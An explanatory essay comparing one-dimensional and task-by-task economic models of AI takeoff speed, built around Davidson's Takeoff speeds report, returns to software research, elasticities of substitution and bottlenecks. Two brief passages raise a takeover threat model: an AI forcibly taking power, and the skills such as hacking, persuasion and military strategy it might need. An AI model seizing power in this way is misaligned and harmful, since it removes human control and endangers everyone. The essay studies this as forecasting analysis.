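# One-dimensional and multi-dimensional models of AI capability in takeoff forecasts

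## What a takeoff forecast calculates and where the two kinds of model differ

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from helping with some human work to doing all of it, and then surpasses what people can do. A takeoff forecast estimates how long that period lasts, which is a separate question from when it happens. Two forecasters can agree on the year in which AI will be able to do every office job but disagree about whether it will be able to do a fifth of that work ten years earlier or only ten months earlier.

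Much of the vocabulary comes from Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson gives several reasons why speed matters. A slow takeoff allows years of work on AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones to come but are not yet dangerous themselves, and he expects safety research on those systems to be especially useful. Governments and the public get more warning. Progress has time to spread between companies and countries, so one actor is less likely to end up with a decisive lead. A slow takeoff also has a drawback, which is that for a given difficulty of building fully capable AI, it brings that AI sooner, because weaker systems arrive earlier and help to build it. According to Davidson's post on the report's takeaways, making takeoff two years shorter in his model delays full automation by about three years.

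### Measures of takeoff speed

Measuring how long takeoff lasts requires a start and an end, and nobody has found a very principled way to choose either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Davidson starts earlier, because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about the period before human level, when AI already matters a great deal to the economy but cannot yet do everything. His main measure, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of the report, is the number of years between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them.

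In that definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if the switch would be profitable and organisations that made it a priority could make the necessary changes within a year. AI can "automate" a task, rather than just "perform" it, only if there are also enough chips to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone doing the task. Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Twenty per cent corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since he puts world output at about $100 trillion and about half of that pays for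 labour.

These forecasts concern what AI could do if organisations chose to use it. Davidson calls growth in this ability capabilities takeoff, and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the growth in AI's actual effect on the world. Impact takeoff could be slower or faster than capabilities takeoff. It would be slower if regulation or caution kept very capable systems out of most workplaces for decades, and faster if the barriers held for a long time and then gave way all at once. In Davidson's extreme case, AI has almost no economic effect until it forcibly takes power.

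Impact is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Davidson uses the time it takes for annual GDP growth to rise from 5% to 20%. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed instead that takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. Davidson generalises this test to the ratio between each doubling time and the next, and calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. Since 1913, each doubling of world output has taken more than half as long as the one before, which puts the ratios in the slow range.

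GDP can be a poor measure of AI capability and can lag behind it. Building a house takes physical materials that cognitive work can't replace, and going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might fall far short of doubling GDP. So Davidson also tracks cognitive output, measured as the number of remote human workers needed to produce the same value, and estimates how long AI would take to go from doubling that output to multiplying it by ten. He trusts his forecasts of capability more than his forecasts of impact, but he acknowledges that measures of capability are hard to observe in practice and that some may be artifacts of the growth model with no clear counterpart in reality.

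### Distance, speed and the feedback loop

Davidson estimates how many years takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. He measures the distance in *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithms improve until one operation does the work that ten did in 2020, a training run of fixed size has ten times as much effective compute as it had then. The distance is the *effective FLOP gap* (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), which is how many times more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was ten thousand times, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

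Speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of spending on training, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. In one of Davidson's illustrations, these grow at 30%, 40% and 40% a year, for a total of 110%. With continuous compounding, effective compute then triples every year, and a gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 13 years to cross.

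This simple division is inadequate because AI itself changes the speed. Every takeoff model contains some version of the same feedback loop. Better AI does part of the research into algorithms and chips, the extra research improves both, and better algorithms and chips produce better AI. Davidson's slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, add investment to this loop, because AI that does more tasks has more economic impact and so attracts more investment. Later modellers have developed this part further. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the takeoff model GATE, Ryan Greenblatt says that GATE explains better than earlier models how earnings from automation pay for new chip factories.

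The feedback loop runs faster through better algorithms, which work immediately on every installed chip, than through better chip designs, which have to be manufactured first. More effective compute allows larger training runs, which increase the range of tasks AI can do, and also puts more AI workers on each task AI can already do. But research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether the loop accelerates or slows down depends on whether the gains from each round of research exceed the extra effort needed for the next.

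One-dimensional and task-by-task models share all of this. They differ only in how they calculate the amount of research a given population of AIs adds when it can do only part of the work.

### Four terms from economics

Economists have long asked the same question about machines, and takeoff modellers borrow their terms. Suppose two cooks, Ruth and Omar, make dumplings. Each dumpling needs one rolled wrapper, which someone then has to fill and fold. A *production function* is a rule that gives the quantity of output for any quantities of inputs. Here, the number of dumplings equals the number of wrappers or the number of foldings, whichever is smaller.

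Ruth can roll 60 wrappers an hour or fold 60 dumplings. Omar can roll 40 or fold 10. Ruth is better at both, but Omar has a *comparative advantage* in rolling, because he gives up only a quarter of a folded dumpling for each wrapper he rolls, while she gives up a whole one. Working separately, they make a total of 38 dumplings an hour. If Omar only rolls and Ruth mostly folds, they make 50.

Now they buy a machine that rolls 6,000 wrappers an hour. Both cooks switch to folding, and output rises to 70. It stays at 70 even if they buy ten more machines, because folding has become the *bottleneck*, the input that limits the total however abundant the others become.

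How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. (Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent.) Between wrappers and folding the elasticity is zero, because extra wrappers cannot replace folding. Between the machine's wrappers and Omar's it is infinite, if customers cannot tell them apart. Most inputs to an economy or a research project lie somewhere between, and the most important threshold is one. If the elasticity is below one, a fixed supply of any essential input limits output, though often at a much higher level than in the cooks' case. If it is one or more, output can grow without limit as the other inputs increase, even if each addition helps less than the last.

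Comparative advantage also determines which tasks machines do and which people do. *Catchup growth technical note*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), states the standard rule that a firm gives a task to machines when they do it at least as cheaply as people. If all tasks are ordered by the machines' comparative advantage, this rule divides them at a single point, with machines doing the tasks on one side and people doing those on the other. The accompanying essay, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, treats an AI takeoff as a movement of that point that increases the automated share of tasks, which economists write as *f*.

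### Two meanings of "dimension"

The wrapper machine is a hundred times better than Ruth at one task and useless at the other. Two modelling choices determine whether a forecast can represent something like it, and people use the word "dimension" for both.

One modelling choice is whether a single number determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's 2023 model, that number is the effective compute of the largest training run so far. In his central case, the equivalent of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them, and each further order of magnitude unlocks more tasks than the last. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), describes the framework as ranking all present and future AIs on a one-dimensional scale. Davidson explains the idea with the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human tasks as a landscape and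 AI as a rising sea. The ground is uneven, so at any moment some tasks are deep under water and others are well above it, but there is only one sea level and places always flood in the same order.

Davidson concedes that this fixed order is a restriction. He lists plentiful training data as one reason AI does well at some tasks, but his model has no separate input for data. He suggests that a more comprehensive model might let developers cross the gap with either more data or more computation. He also accepts that automating one task can make a neighbouring task easier to automate, whatever the size of the training run, by standardising the workflow around it. He leaves this effect out because it seems small next to his uncertainty about training requirements. He answers the objection that nobody could measure the percentage of tasks AI can do by saying that a sceptic may read the percentage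 as an "arbitrary one-dimensional scale" on which AI improves between today and full automation.

The other choice is whether to treat all AI output as interchangeable. If an hour of AI work counts as the same research input whatever the task, ten times as many AI workers supply ten times as much input. If the model tracks output task by task, extra work on one task may add little to the total when other tasks lag behind. Davidson's model keeps the tasks separate. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account, it combines economic models of automation, such as that of Aghion, Jones and Jones, with Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, a framework that forecasts when advanced AI will arrive from the computation required to train it. The separate tasks come from the economic models, and the model's single scale comes from Cotra's framework.

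| What fixes the tasks AI can do | How AI output adds up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One capability scale | One interchangeable output | Research input rises in proportion to the number of AI workers |
| One capability scale | Task by task | Davidson's 2023 model |
| Several scales | Task by task | A model in which computation and data each unlock different tasks |

The missing combination, several scales with one output, has little use. If all output is interchangeable, AI can spend its time on what it does best, and its weaknesses don't reduce output.

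Davidson's own usage shows how easy it is to confuse the two meanings. The "arbitrary" scale in his reply to the sceptic belongs to his task-by-task model. Yet in his post he complains that the evidence from brain size treats intelligence as one-dimensional and so ignores comparative advantage. He adds in a footnote that his one-dimensional model, evidently a different model from the one in the report, predicts a faster takeoff.

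The terms are clearer if *one-dimensional model* refers only to a model with one interchangeable output, *multi-dimensional* or *task-by-task* describes a model that keeps tasks separate, and *capability scale* refers to a measure of what AI can do. By these definitions, Davidson's model is multi-dimensional with a single capability scale. Its total cognitive output is one number, but the model is still multi-dimensional because he calculates that number from the separate contributions of people and AIs to different tasks.

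The choice between a one-dimensional and a multi-dimensional model hardly matters at the start and end of takeoff. In the simplest version of Davidson's model of software research, input is proportional to the number of human researchers before any automation, and to the computation running AIs once AI does every task, so one quantity is enough in both cases. The two kinds of model differ in between, while AI does some tasks and people do the others. A takeoff forecast has to estimate how long this period lasts.

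## The case for treating AI output as one quantity

The simplest way to model the period when people and AIs share the research is to count the AIs as extra researchers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people working on algorithms and runs 50,000 copies of an AI, and each copy gets through a hundredth as much research in a year as a person does. The AIs add the work of 500 people, so the laboratory has the research input of 1,500. As a formula:

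R = L + qN

Here R is research input per year, L is the number of human researchers, N is the number of AI copies, and q is the output of one copy relative to a person. The formula has no term for what the AIs work on. It also gives the same R for 50,000 copies that each produce a hundredth of a person's output, 500 copies that each match a person, and five copies that each produce as much as a hundred people.

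This way of counting comes from the economics of human research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, traces it to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which measures research in "efficiency units" and does not distinguish between types of researcher. The standard models of AI speeding up its own development inherited it, including those of Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2025).

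### How research input feeds back into itself

More research makes algorithms more efficient, which lets the same chips run more copies (a higher N), better copies (a higher q) or some of each. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the *returns to software research*, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If S is that total and A is algorithmic efficiency, A is proportional to S^r.

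The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the threshold with 1,000 AIs that do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose they take a year to double S. Efficiency has then risen by a factor of 2^r, so the same chips can run 1,000 × 2^r AIs. Doubling S again takes twice as much work. If r is 1, 2,000 AIs do this work in another year. If r is above 1, more than 2,000 AIs do it in less than a year. The table continues the example for several values of r, assuming for simplicity that the AIs adopt the better algorithms only at the end of each doubling.

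| r | AIs after the first doubling of S | Time for the second doubling | Time for the third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 2,000 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 2,378 | 10 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 4,000 | 6 months | 3 months |

The algebra gives the same answer. When AIs do all the research, R is proportional to A and therefore to S^r. The growth rate of S is R/S, which is proportional to S^(r−1) and rises over time only if r is above 1. In that case, efficiency would in theory become infinite in a finite time. Davidson calls this a software-only singularity, though he expects worsening returns to end it well before that point.

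The condition is stricter while people still do part of the work. If the number of people is fixed and AIs supply a share s = qN/(L + qN) of total research input, R grows s times as fast as efficiency. Efficiency grows r times as fast as S, so progress accelerates only when s × r is above 1. At the laboratory with 1,000 people and AIs worth 500, s is a third, so r would have to exceed 3. Acceleration begins once AIs supply more than half the research if r is 2, or more than four fifths if r is 1.25. In a one-dimensional model, the AIs don't have to master any particular task for this to happen, and enough weak AIs can set off the same acceleration as a few brilliant ones.

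The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but its initial speed depends on qN. Davidson roughly estimated this speed for the moment when AI first takes over all the research. He supposed that 20,000 good researchers could double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 years of work per doubling. He also supposed that diminishing returns would make a doubling a hundred times harder by the time AI could do everything, so it would take 4 million years of work. On fairly cautious assumptions about computing costs, a developer could run 100 million AIs, each as productive as a person. They would complete the first doubling in about two weeks by this arithmetic, though Davidson put it at about a month.

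Davidson also found that the acceleration after full automation is gradual. With any diminishing returns at all, each doubling of AI output takes more work than the last, so it takes more than half as long as the last. The speedup during the transition to full automation can be much larger. If AI output took a year to double just before full automation and a week just after, it would be doubling 52 times as fast. Davidson therefore expects any fast takeoff to begin with a quick transition to full automation, the period in which one-dimensional and task-by-task models disagree.

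### Estimates of r

The 2023 estimates relied mostly on image recognition. For the main model in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson divided the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency on a standard image benchmark (52%) by the growth rate of spending on computer-vision research (20%) to get roughly 2.5. He then halved this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers get quick feedback on a benchmark and would make slower progress on something nobody had built yet. In his simulations, r ranged from 0.8 to 5.

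An appendix to the same report estimates r at the point when AI takes over software research. Davidson first considers only improvements that let the same AI run on less computation, which raises N and leaves q unchanged. Image-recognition data from 2012 to 2017 gave an r of 2.9. He cut this to 2.2 because the number of researchers working on that benchmark had probably grown faster than the field as a whole, and then to 1.7 because some of the gains came from a one-off increase in attention to computing costs. He cut it again to 1.1 because returns should worsen as algorithms approach their limits. This left him about 50% confident that efficiency gains alone would produce ever faster progress.

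Davidson checked this against a survey by Sherry and Thompson of algorithms from across computer science, most of them unrelated to AI. After the same correction for worsening returns, the survey data gave an r of 1.6 for problems with a billion data points and 0.9 for problems with a million. These values fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and Davidson knew of no principled way to choose between the problem sizes.

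Next he allowed for research that makes AIs smarter as well as more efficient, which raised his guess for r to about 3 and his confidence to 85%. He then considered that testing new algorithms takes computation, which is limited if the number of chips is fixed. When AIs become twice as efficient, an experiment can take half as much computation, so the same chips can run twice as many. But he thought computation would probably become a limit eventually, and lowered r to 2. Some past progress may also have come from adapting algorithms to bigger computers, which would stop if computers stopped getting bigger. His final confidence was 65%, with software improving by two or three orders of magnitude before the doublings began to slow.

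Eth and Davidson (2025) and Davidson and Houlden (2025) also derived conditions for ever faster software progress but, as Tadepalli points out, they assumed that AI research is already fully automated. Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, based on how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed set of tasks. Davidson's comparable efficiency-only figure, from three years earlier, was almost the same. Tadepalli's estimate relies on published estimates of efficiency progress that differ by a factor of ten. Efficiency data alone can't yet settle whether r is above 1, and the case for a value well above 1 depends on how much value is assigned to AIs becoming smarter.

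### Trading number against quality

A one-dimensional model needs an exchange rate between more AIs and better ones. The easiest kind of quality to convert is speed. A thousand researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and economists represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With Davidson's preferred power of two thirds, a thousand researchers make a hundred times as much progress as one. A single AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person avoids this duplication and makes a thousand times as much progress, ten times more than the thousand researchers. Davidson multiplied this factor of ten by three because AIs don't sleep or take time off, and by two for better motivation, to get a q of about 60 for AIs that can do everything a researcher does.

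For intelligence, Davidson relied partly on an experiment by Andy Jones (2021), who trained programs to play the board game Hex. A program with ten times as much training computation could get the same results with a fifteenth of the computation during play. Davidson simplified this to an even trade between the two. In his example, a developer has 1,000 units of computation and uses half to train an AI and half to run copies of it. Research then halves the computation needed for each. If the developer trains the same AI again, it uses 250 units for training and 750 for running copies, which each need half as much computation as before, and gets three times as much research. If it uses 500 units to train a smarter AI instead, it gets four times as much. The returns from more efficient training and more efficient running add together in this example, so progress accelerates if their sum is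 above 1, even when neither is above 1 on its own. This is one reason Davidson's estimate of r rose when he allowed for smarter AIs.

Davidson derived an even better exchange rate from human brains. He combined the correlation between brain size and IQ with the correlation between IQ and productivity and, "extrapolating heroically", concluded that a brain twice the size would be about eight times as productive. Among his open questions, he notes that the relationship between brain size and output bears on takeoff speed in a one-dimensional model of intelligence. Such a model predicts a fast takeoff. If q rises eightfold whenever an AI doubles in size, an AI worth a hundredth of a researcher needs to be only about 4.6 times bigger to be worth a whole one. By Davidson's rule that training computation rises with the square of size, that takes a little over 20 times as much computation, or about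 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with his best guess of four orders of magnitude for the effective FLOP gap in his task-by-task model.

Evidence from board games counts against such a short crossing. Davidson cites the research group AI Impacts, which found that computers took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts. He says this is in tension with the one-dimensional model and suggests possible explanations, such as slow growth in investment and AI not helping to write the programs. Unevenness between tasks is a less natural explanation, because each game is a single task.

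There are also differences in quality that no realistic number of copies can make up for. Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman commissioned a comparison of the chess programs Fritz, from 1998, and Stockfish, from 2021. The results, which Davidson discusses, suggest that older programs would need more than ten orders of magnitude more computation to match the best play of newer ones. An exchange rate exists in theory, but nobody could ever supply the computation it requires. Davidson also expects some software progress to let AIs do things that older AIs couldn't have done even with almost unlimited time to think, so the older AI's q for those things is zero.

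Tadepalli makes a similar objection using human researchers. R = L + qN implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Having more researchers seems to make up for lower ability when the weaker researchers can make some progress on every part of a problem, as a Hex program can by searching through more moves. It doesn't when none of them can do one of the necessary steps.

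### Arguments for a single quantity

There are good reasons to start with one number. General training tends to improve many skills together, though it takes statistical analysis to tell whether a common factor explains most of the differences between AI systems. Davidson also explains why AI might become able to do different jobs at about the same time, even if it gains the underlying skills one by one. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and AI is too awkward to use in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. Because the jobs overlap so much, AI is of little use in any of them until it has mastered most of the 100 tasks, and soon afterwards it can do nearly all of every job. The period of partial automation is then short, so a model that misrepresents that period is inaccurate only briefly.

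AI labour is also unusually mobile. A laboratory can stop running one AI on a set of chips and start running another much faster than it could retrain a chip designer as a statistician. Davidson relies on this when he argues that AI could replace human workers many times over soon after it becomes able to do their work, since nobody would have to make special chips for it. If part of the research falls behind and AIs can do it, the laboratory can assign as many of them to it as it likes.

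A one-dimensional model also has fewer parameters to guess. A task-by-task model requires estimates of the computation needed to train and run AI for every fraction of tasks. Davidson had little evidence for these, so he generated the whole training curve from the effective FLOP gap. He assumed that getting from 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many orders of magnitude as getting from 20% to 100%, although his best guess was that the two distances are about equal or that the first is longer. That guess would have implied, in some scenarios, that existing AI could already do far more than it evidently could. The advantage of having fewer parameters is smaller than it looks, because a one-dimensional model still needs a forecast of q, which requires judging how much an AI's weaknesses reduce its usefulness.

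The most rigorous argument is that the two kinds of model agree once AI can do every task. In the simplest version of Davidson's task-by-task model, research input is L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is human labor, f is the automated share of tasks, and C is the efficiency-adjusted computation that runs the AIs. When f reaches 1, research input equals C, so a single quantity suits analyses that start from full automation.

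Tadepalli proves the stronger result that the simple sum can be exactly right long before full automation. In his model, people can do every task, and AIs are equally productive at every task they can do. Total research is then L plus the AIs' contribution, measured in human researchers, whenever the share of tasks AIs can do is at least as large as their share of the combined workforce. At the laboratory with 1,000 people and AIs worth 500, the AIs are a third of the workforce. If they can do at least a third of the tasks, the laboratory can spread the equivalent of 1,500 researchers evenly across all the research, and no task is short of labour. If it later runs AIs worth 99,000 people, they must be able to do at least 99% of the tasks, or there will be too few people for the rest. So the one-dimensional model is safest when AI labour is scarce or can do almost anything, and least safe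 when it is abundant but can't do some of the work.

### What the model assumes away

R = L + qN has only one q, so it assumes that an AI's productivity relative to a person is the same on every task. If that were true, neither people nor AIs would gain anything from specialising. Ruth, the better of the two dumpling cooks, can roll 60 wrappers an hour or fold 60 dumplings. If Omar could roll 40 or fold 40, he would be two thirds as productive as Ruth at both tasks. Together they would make 50 dumplings an hour if each did both tasks, and they couldn't make more by splitting the work.

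The real Omar rolls 40 wrappers an hour but folds only 10. Alone he makes 8 dumplings an hour to Ruth's 30, so his q is about 0.27 and the formula gives a total of 38. They actually make 50, because he leaves the folding to her. No sensible way of measuring q gives the right answer for the machine that rolls 6,000 wrappers an hour and folds nothing. It makes no dumplings alone, which suggests a q of zero. Its average speed over the two tasks is 50 times Ruth's, which suggests that it will add 1,500 dumplings an hour. When the cooks bought it, output rose by 20. A one-dimensional model can underestimate or overestimate how much an uneven helper adds.

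A one-dimensional model can also include scarce inputs other than labour. For research on chips, Davidson gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 and laboratory equipment and other physical capital a weight of 0.3. If the labour term is L + qN, multiplying it by ten while the equipment stays the same multiplies research input by about five. A lower elasticity of substitution would cap research input. In Davidson's model of the whole economy, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology don't change. How tightly a shortage of computation limits AI research is an empirical question, but someone who expects a tight limit can still count all the researchers in one sum.

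A more basic objection is that AIs are nothing like extra human researchers. They work at different speeds, copies can share what they have learned, and an AI that writes everyone's code is more like a faster way of working than a new colleague. The usual reply is that q is only a unit of measurement. Like Davidson's unit of cognitive output, the remote human worker, it can account for differences in speed, working hours and coordination. If coding assistants double the progress of 1,000 researchers, the AIs count as another 1,000.

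The reply works for a team of fixed size but is less convincing when the team changes, because an assistant's contribution depends on the people it assists. If the laboratory hires another 1,000 researchers and gives them the same assistants, the AIs' contribution doubles even though the AIs are no better. Davidson acknowledges that until AI can do every cognitive task, people and AIs complement each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the output is due to AI alone. His example is a team whose output is the number of people multiplied by the number of AIs. Ten people with ten AIs produce 100 units, but either group alone produces nothing, so no value of q describes what one AI adds.

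## The case for modelling AI task by task

When a team's output equals its people multiplied by its AIs, each group does something the other can't. Task-by-task models start from that dependence. They can represent an AI that writes excellent code but can't judge which experiment to run, without averaging its strengths and weaknesses into a single capability score, q.

### From factory machines to AI research

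The approach comes from economists who study automation. In 1998 Joseph Zeira modelled industrial production as a set of steps that a firm could carry out with either workers or machines. Automation meant moving a step from workers to machines. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later made the steps harder to substitute for one another and applied the same structure to scientific research. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added an opposing process, in which the economy keeps creating new tasks that people do better than machines.

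A model of AI needs some way for machines to take over work that people used to do. Leaving tasks out and assuming only that AI makes machines more productive is simpler, but it isn't enough. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain why in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of this literature, following Acemoglu and Restrepo. If machines can't easily replace workers, better machines turn labour into the bottleneck. Output rises somewhat, and the share of income going to wages grows until it is nearly all of it. In recent decades that share has fallen instead, especially in the industries that automated most.

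Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since applied a task-based model to the history of the US economy. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They argue that the main benefit of automation is that it moves more and more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

Davidson brought the approach into takeoff forecasting. He writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he had studied most mainstream growth models for an earlier project and found nothing more promising for the period when AI does only part of the work. He names the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones and a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson as forerunners.

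### From separate tasks to total research

Suppose software research consists of N tasks of equal weight (a task with twice the weight counts as two). The simplest rule for combining them, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, is to multiply the inputs to all the tasks and take the Nth root. If any task gets no input, the total is zero. A laboratory therefore does best to spread its researchers evenly, because neglecting one task makes work on the others less productive.

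Now let AI take over a fraction f of the tasks. The L human researchers leave those tasks and divide their time among the other (1−f)N, so each of these gets L/((1−f)N) people. The AIs supply as much labour as C people would on the tasks they can do, and each of their fN tasks gets C/(fN). If the scale is set so that L people working alone supply L units of research, the rule gives:

R = k × L^(1−f) × C^f, where k = 1/(f^f × (1−f)^(1−f))

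Davidson drops the factor k as unimportant, which leaves his simple version, L^(1−f) × C^f. The factor represents the gain from specialising. It is 1 when AI does none or all of the tasks, and reaches its maximum of 2 when AI does half. With 1,000 people, AIs worth another 1,000, and half the tasks automated, the full formula gives 2,000, the same as adding the two groups. The simple version gives 1,000, as though the AIs had contributed nothing. Dropping k is harmless once C is thousands of times larger than L, which is the case that interests Davidson.

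The automated share f is now an exponent, so it determines how much extra AI labour increases research. Doubling the number of AIs raises total research by 19% if they can do a quarter of the tasks and by 68% if they can do three quarters. If they can do a quarter, multiplying total research by ten would take ten thousand times as many AIs. In a one-dimensional model, ten times as many are enough once AIs supply most of the research.

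### What the elasticity does

Cobb–Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one. A more general formula lets it take any value, σ. In the form that Tadepalli derives from the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, it is:

R = [f^(1/σ) × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula applies when AIs get through at least as much work on each of their tasks as people do on each of the others. If the AIs are too few for that, people help with the automated tasks as well, and total research is L + C. (Many papers, including Davidson's, use a parameter ρ instead of σ. As Trammell and Korinek explain, σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a ρ of zero is Cobb–Douglas and a negative ρ means an elasticity below one.)

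The effect of σ is clearest when L and f are fixed and the number of AIs grows without limit. If σ is above one, the AI term eventually far exceeds the human one, and total research rises in proportion to C. As σ approaches infinity, the formula becomes L + C, so the one-dimensional model is the special case in which any task can substitute for any other. If σ is exactly one, research still grows without limit, but only as fast as C^f.

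Below one, the exponent on C is negative, so the AI term shrinks towards zero as the AIs multiply, and total research approaches a ceiling:

L/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

As σ approaches zero, the ceiling falls to L/(1−f). This is the case of the two cooks and their wrapper machine, where the machine can only free both of them to fold. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do without AI.

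| Automated share f | σ near 0 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2 | No ceiling |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 | No ceiling |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 64 | No ceiling |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | No ceiling |

Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes σ two thirds, though he calls the evidence for it only weakly relevant. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he concludes that automating half of all tasks would multiply output by at least two and at most eight. The minimum is two because he doesn't count a task as automated until AIs produce at least as much of it as people would. People then have twice as much time for each remaining task, and if AIs only match that increase on the automated tasks, output on every task doubles. The first column of the table therefore also shows the smallest gain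 that automation can produce at any elasticity.

Economists call this mechanism the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why a growing share of spending goes to activities such as live entertainment, where productivity hardly rises. Davidson, answering questions about his report, imagines AI multiplying the number of therapists by a hundred. The therapy industry doesn't become a hundred times more valuable, because the price of therapy falls. Whatever AI makes abundant becomes less important, and the tasks with low output limit what the rest can contribute.

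### People fill the gaps

The strongest reason to model AI task by task is that an AI with large gaps in its abilities can still be very useful as long as people fill them. In a field of research with 100 equal tasks, when AI learns five, people do the other 95 and have about 5% more time for each. When it has learned 15, they have 18% more, and when it has learned 50, they have twice as much. Research speeds up with each task AI learns, in whatever order it learns them.

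This is hard to represent in a one-dimensional model. Like the wrapper machine, an AI that can do 15 of the 100 tasks brilliantly would complete nothing by itself, which suggests a q of zero until it learns the last task. A modeller who chose a positive q instead would already be assuming how much the AI's gaps matter.

The argument supports gradual acceleration, which is not necessarily slow. When AI goes from performing 90 of 100 tasks to 99, people's time for each remaining task rises from 10 times the original to 100 times, a much bigger gain than all the earlier steps combined. If the elasticity is below one, the ceiling also disappears once AI learns the last task. Davidson thinks progress will probably be continuous but could still be very fast. In the simple version of his whole-economy model, a quick move from less than 10% of cognitive tasks to more than 80% could cut the doubling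 time of world output from about 20 years to about two. The speed of that move depends largely on the effective FLOP gap.

The benefit of automating some tasks also depends on whether people can do the remaining tasks without holding the AIs up. If someone has to spend an afternoon explaining a problem that an AI then solves in a minute, most of the benefit disappears. The formula leaves out the time spent passing work back and forth. Where this takes a long time, AI's early skills add little, and the gains arrive together once it can do whole jobs.

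Gradual acceleration is less reassuring to someone who worries about a single dangerous ability. Davidson concedes that his analysis is much less relevant if an AI that excels at a few tasks but cannot do most others could cause a catastrophe. He thinks this is unlikely because he believes AI would need almost every skill in at least one broad area, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy, to seize power. He guesses that such an AI could do more than 70% of all cognitive tasks.

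### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model uses the constant-elasticity formula in three separate production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each period, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines which tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much research and other output people, AIs and equipment produce together, and updates the quality of algorithms and chips and the money available for the next period.

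Every task has two thresholds. The first is the effective compute developers need to train an AI that can do the task. The second is the computation they need to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it. In Davidson's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has not automated email until developers can run enough copies to write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Above that level, people are better off spending their time on something else. The second threshold can also rise as other tasks are automated. If people who used to write emails take up coding, AIs have to produce more code before they can replace all the coders.

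The running thresholds are closer together than the training thresholds. In Davidson's central case, an AI needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second to do a person's work on the easiest fifth of tasks and 10¹⁷ on the hardest. That is a factor of 100, compared with 10,000 for training. One reason for the difference is that an AI that needs ten times as much computation to run typically needs a hundred times as much to train. Some skills also need long training exercises, which increase the computation needed to train the AI but not to run it.

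The training threshold almost always determines when AI takes over a research task, because few people work in AI research and computation is plentiful by the time AI is good enough to replace them. In Davidson's model, investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential when it can do about 6% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and about a tenth of the world's computation soon goes to running AIs on software research. Davidson started the model with 1.6 million people in software research in 2022, which he admits is 10 to 100 times too many. The error hardly affects the results, since even that many people would be easy to replace.

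Davidson's best guesses imply that developers who had just trained an AI able to do every task would have enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it. Some of that computing power could make up for a smaller training run. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which having a model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and pick the best improved its results as much as making it 30 times bigger. He thinks that letting AIs think for longer could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Davidson's takeoff model can include this effect, which brings back part of the one-dimensional approach by letting quantity make up for quality within a task.

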